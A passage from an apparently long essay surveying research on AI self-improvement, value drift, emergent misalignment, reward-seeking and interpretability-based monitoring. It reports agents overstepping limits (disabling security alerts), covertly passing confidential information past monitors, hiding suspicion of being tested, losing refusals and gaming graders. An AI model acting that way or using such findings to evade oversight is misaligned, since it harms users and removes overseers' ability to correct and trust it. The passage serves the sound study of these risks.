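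An AI can also misunderstand instructions it is trying to follow. OpenAI reports that a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction applied to monitoring notifications. Having an AI ask when it is unsure does not protect against such mistakes, because an AI that has misread an instruction may not be unsure about it.

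Over the centuries, rivals could also learn which arguments mislead a frozen interpreter. If it started afresh for each case, it would not remember being fooled. The enforcer could brief it on past tricks, but whoever wrote the briefing would then have some influence over its rulings.

Current self-improving systems have a milder version of the same problem. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues worked with AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep the changes that score best. When the evaluator stayed fixed, progress stalled because it scored all the strong candidates about equally. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, periodically replaces its AI evaluators, but only with ones that do better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. In one experiment, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the best AI writer it produced, compared with 21.8% for a writer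 developed under a fixed evaluator.

An enforcer could do something similar by treating the original interpreter's rulings as the fixed examples and letting newer judges handle daily cases. It would have to do a lot of rechecking, though, because the Red Queen Gödel Machine discards all of the old evaluator's scores whenever it adopts a new one. Iacob and colleagues also point out that fixed examples limit what an evaluator can measure. For example, a judge might agree with every old ruling on bombs and nerve gas and still misunderstand self-copying machines.

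### Reading the minds of current models

If overseers could reliably read an AI's internal computations, they would depend much less on its own reports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this made of two language models. One turns a pattern of activity inside an AI into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

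Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is one of the warning signs Finnveden and colleagues would want testers to look for. But the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods.

Anthropic now runs production monitors supported by tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues,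 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Models may be getting harder to monitor from the outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

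Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, at least 99% of them were easy to interpret.

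*AGI and Lock-in* cites earlier work in which Cammarata and others at OpenAI explained a small part of a network in great detail, and suggests that many copies of an AGI might one day do the same for a whole network. If Cammarata is right, that goal is closer than it seemed. Testers would still have to work out what an AI would do in a crisis from millions of understandable parts. But the image model shows that design can greatly affect how readable a network is, so an enforcer could favour readable designs for its successors. If readable designs were less capable than others, the enforcer would also have to stop its rivals from using the more capable ones.

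## Experiments on AI systems that change themselves or train others

Several researchers have let language models rewrite their own instructions, keep notes on their own work or train on their own output, and then checked whether the models still behaved as before. In one run, stated values lasted through 100 rewrites. In another experiment, an agent's tendency to refuse harmful requests fell by almost half in three rounds. No researcher has given an AI a constitution to enforce and then observed it upgrading itself.

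### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models, the newest from late 2025, control of their own system prompt, the instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round it drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov told the model to improve itself in some runs and to make itself happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but one run of GPT-4o continued to 101.

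The values stated in the prompts changed little. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt, and no model adopted a value such as deception or seeking power. GPT-4o kept these values through 100 rewrites.

A simple explanation for this stability is that the rewriting never changed the models' weights. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any prompt. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. If somebody erased such a prompt, the model would probably write much the same one again. This resembles the regrowth that Goertzel wants to build into an AI, but here it depends on the weights, so an enforcer would still have to protect them.

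In 22 of the 54 runs, a new prompt lost all the vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier one had contained. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It found no loss of ability in its own tests. A constitution shortened like this might pass every everyday test even though it had lost its rules for emergencies. When the task was to improve, 99% of the prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31% when the task was to become happier.

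Stroganov then checked whether the changes that models had adopted as improvements actually helped. Each model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed.

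| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The new prompt won only 18 of the 76 comparisons. GPT-4o called one of its revisions a "remarkable evolution", though the changes were mostly swapped adjectives. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and its answers got wordier and less concrete. None of the models' 631 notes and explanations mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

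In the audit, the two Claude models rejected about 70% of their own drafts and stopped by themselves in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o rejected less than 4% of its drafts and stopped by itself in one run out of nine. The audit measured the quality of answers rather than values, but an enforcer would also benefit from knowing when to stop, because every upgrade carries some risk. An enforcer that judged its upgrades as GPT-4o did could take that risk 100 times and gain nothing.

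*SAHOO* instead measures drift after every cycle and halts if it gets too large. Qwen3-8B worked on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles each. The drift index combined changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of the model's output, and its limit of 0.44 was based on 18 trial tasks. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, while scores rose by 18% in coding, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness. All 170 rule violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

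These numbers are weak evidence about values. The cycles appear to have revised the model's answers rather than the model itself, and the index rises whenever an answer changes, even for the better. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that settled, 27.5% and 91.5%. Its most relevant result for an enforcer is that early gains came with little drift and later gains with more. If that holds for real upgrades, an enforcer should be most suspicious of small improvements that come late in a series.

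### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent can also change its behaviour by keeping notes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed. With the notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This happened even though nobody had tried to corrupt the agent.

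Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance that included a rating for each action. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did whatever had earned good ratings before, even when it harmed the people they were supposed to help. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. An enforcer's inspectors could make the same mistake if their records showed that quick approvals earned good ratings.

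Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that followed a GPT-4o web agent for 106 steps. Memories of tasks it had carried out made the agent more inclined to act unsafely, while memories of refusals made it safer but also led it to turn down more legitimate requests.

An enforcer could easily undo this kind of drift by deleting the notes, which would restore the original agent because its weights never changed. This is good evidence for resetting routine inspectors after every visit, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, though some AIs would need their notes to do their work.

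Groups of agents may be harder to reset. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cites an experiment in which repeated feedback on their tasks was enough for agents with fixed weights to develop covert ways of passing on confidential information, despite explicit rules against it and monitoring of their messages. If a group of an enforcer's AIs developed such methods, the enforcer might have to reset all of them at once, because any agent it didn't reset could teach the methods to the rest.

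### Models that train on their own output

Training changes a model's weights, so an enforcer can reliably undo the change only if it has kept an earlier copy. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps on coding problems that the models set for themselves. The models' scores on a safety test, given every ten steps, gradually declined. The researchers also tested an agent that had trained itself to use a computer. It had lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

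A later experiment produced a much larger change from material that looks harmless. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had a model answer a question shown with an extra remark, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and then trained it to give the same kind of answer without the remark. The trained model became the teacher for the next round. The training questions were 20 harmful requests, all of which the models answered safely at the start.

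Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the trained models on 440 other harmful requests. When the remark was "Excellent", Phi-4 14B went from complying with 26% of the requests to 94%, and Qwen3 14B from 31% to 97%. Their performance in mathematics stayed intact. In another version, a simulated user praised the model for refusing, and compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

The researchers suspect that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. Safety training acts mainly on those first words, so a model that stops opening with a refusal may go on to comply. They have only partly tested this explanation.

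The effect did not always appear:

- The remark "Do not help with my request" did not raise compliance.
- Training on randomly chosen harmless questions had no such effect. But when the researchers used a search method to pick particular harmless questions, compliance reached between 53% and 83%.
- Larger models changed more than smaller ones. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant, while one with 32 billion rose by 64 percentage points.

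The headline figures come from near the worst point of each run, because the researchers used a separate set of questions to pick the stage at which the model was most misaligned. Longer training eventually turned the output into nonsense. A gate that tested refusals after every round would have caught the problem long before compliance reached 94%, but one that tested only mathematics would have missed it, much as the limited gate of Moser and colleagues approves a system that is getting worse. The trend with model size is more worrying, because an enforcer would be far larger than any model in the experiment.

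A model retrained on its own output can also change by chance. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that when a model repeatedly learns from samples of its own answers, their expected variety can shrink even though the average change is zero. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and in each round it adopts the proportions found in a sample of ten responses. At first, two responses drawn at random differ 50% of the time. After ten rounds, they differ about 17% of the time on average.

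Pu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the rarest patterns disappear soonest. An enforcer trained on generated examples could lose a rule for rare emergencies even without any pressure to drop it. They also cite a partial remedy, which is to keep the original examples in the training data alongside the generated ones. For an enforcer, that would mean training every successor on the founders' rulings, including those on cases that almost never arise.

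### Runs in which safety improved

Values do not always decay. Pu and colleagues describe a method, ReSI, that produces several candidates in each round and promotes the one with the largest gain in safety. To qualify, a candidate must still follow instructions and answer legitimate requests well enough compared with the original model. Four models went through one to three rounds, and the final tests included kinds of attack that were new to them.

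In another method, SIGMA, a model trains on tasks drawn from a specification, a document that sets out how it should behave, and grades its own answers. After one round, the model did better on safety tests and kept its general abilities. This is the closest of these experiments to an AI that trains itself to follow a constitution, but one round is little evidence of what would happen over 100.

Both methods aim directly at safety, while the agents that lost their refusals were trying to get better at something else. Fixed standards also seem to matter. In one study that Pu and colleagues discuss, an agent's skills developed together with the evaluator that judged them. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points, almost everything passed one measure of report-writing. The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its fixed examples for this reason.

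In most of the longer runs, researchers measured only ability, not values. A coding agent called SICA edited its own program 15 times, raising its score on 50 programming tasks from 17% to a peak of 53%. Hyperagents, the system in which Roesner and Kohno planted a bad instruction, has run for 100 rounds of search. Pu and colleagues found few studies that tracked both ability and safety after a system began revising its own method of improvement.

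### Why these results do not give a failure rate

These results don't give a reliable estimate of e, the risk per upgrade in the compounding formula. If the agent with the notes lost the same proportion of its refusals in each round, it lost about 18% a round. An enforcer with an 18% risk per upgrade would have less than one chance in a billion of keeping its values intact through 106 upgrades. GPT-4o's stated values survived 100 rewrites, but even if the rewrites were independent trials, that result would be compatible with any risk up to about 3% per rewrite. The chance of keeping values intact through 106 upgrades is about 4% if the risk per upgrade is 3%, and 100% if the risk is zero.

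The experiments are therefore compatible with almost any answer, and they also measure the wrong things. Refusing harmful requests is a behavior added by safety training, and a model can lose it without acquiring a new aim. A prompt contains what a model writes about itself, which may have little to do with how it acts.

The experiments also differ from an enforcer's upgrades, in some ways that suggest an enforcer would do better and others that suggest it would do worse. Many of the researchers were looking for failures, and few tested a model's values before accepting a change. An enforcer's designers would build for stability and test for it constantly, so they should do better. But the models in these experiments had no reason to hide a change from the people testing them, and no rival was trying to corrupt them. They also hadn't designed their own goals, as a later enforcer might have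 helped to do. The experiments do establish that drift can begin with harmless material, and that people can miss it if they test for something else.

### Side effects of a single round of training

Even one round of training can change far more than its designers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were hostile or dangerous, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

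The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. It was also almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o mini. A model trained to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared gave hostile answers only when that phrase was present. This is a simple real version of the inspector that behaves well until somebody shows it a particular number.

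Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and sabotage in other settings. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

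An enforcer that trains inspectors to imagine how rivals might build a weapon should therefore make the purpose clear in the training examples. It may also be able to repair a mistake with little extra training, but only once someone has noticed the problem. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour.

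Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers written by a misaligned model also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

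This generally failed when the two models came from different base models, and also when the second model only read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

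If each successor to an enforcer starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on its output, it may inherit loyalty to the constitution, but it may also inherit a fault that no reviewer can see in the data. Two lines of AI with separate designs, like the joint inspection teams that Shulman imagined, would be less likely to pass faults to each other. Separate designs may not protect against a deliberate attack, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), who found a systematic way to select training examples that pass on a chosen trait even though they are unrelated to it.

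*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* cautions that findings such as emergent misalignment do not by themselves show drift across updates, because they come from one deliberate round of training. The experiment with "Excellent" and "I like Owls" is closer to the enforcer's problem, since its effect built up over successive rounds and the starting model was safe.

### Learning to please the grader

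A model that does well in training may have learned to care about the task or about whoever grades it. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, tried to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

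An enforcer's gate is a kind of grader. Designers who train candidates until they pass it may select for an AI that aims to satisfy the gate and would uphold the constitution only as long as the gate rewarded it for doing so. Ordinary tests could not reveal this aim, because such an AI would behave like one that aimed to uphold the constitution as long as the gate and the constitution required the same things. The method that Højmark and colleagues used might reveal it, since it makes the model falsely believe that the two conflict. It would work only on a candidate that believed this, and a more capable one might not.

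*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because every training environment gives rewards. An enforcer's successor would need very varied training to cope with a whole civilization, so its training could strongly favour reward-seeking.

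If the designers could make every environment reward upholding the constitution, an AI that upheld it might also do well in all of them. But an AI that simply sought reward would do just as well, and would do better wherever the designers had made a scoring mistake.

### How far AI now builds the next AI

AI already does much of the work of developing its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers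 chose to hand over, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) repeats this caution.

People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea behind it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed about two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who handled later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. Later training does much to shape how a model behaves, so in this case people were still responsible for the work most closely connected with values. One researcher had no confidence that people would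 keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people also set the priorities, assess the results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a process in which people must approve every step but can no longer follow the work, and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Few judges may be willing to overrule the program, even though they know the subject well and the program is simple. People reviewing a superhuman AI's plans for an even more capable one would find it much harder to object.

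Even if AIs improve themselves rapidly, an enforcer might have time to test its upgrades. Conitzer quotes Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), in which Favaro and Clark argue that recursive improvement would not by itself immediately change industry or society. A more intelligent AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. If Favaro and Clark are right, the enforcer's rivals would also need time to turn their discoveries into factories and weapons, and the enforcer could use that time to test its next upgrade.

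Some researchers hope to use AI to keep later AIs aligned. Conitzer doubts that people can hand over all of this work, because creating the AI that takes it over would be the last alignment work they did. People would be in that position from the start with an enforcer that built its own successors, since they could examine the first version but AIs descended from it would carry out every later check.
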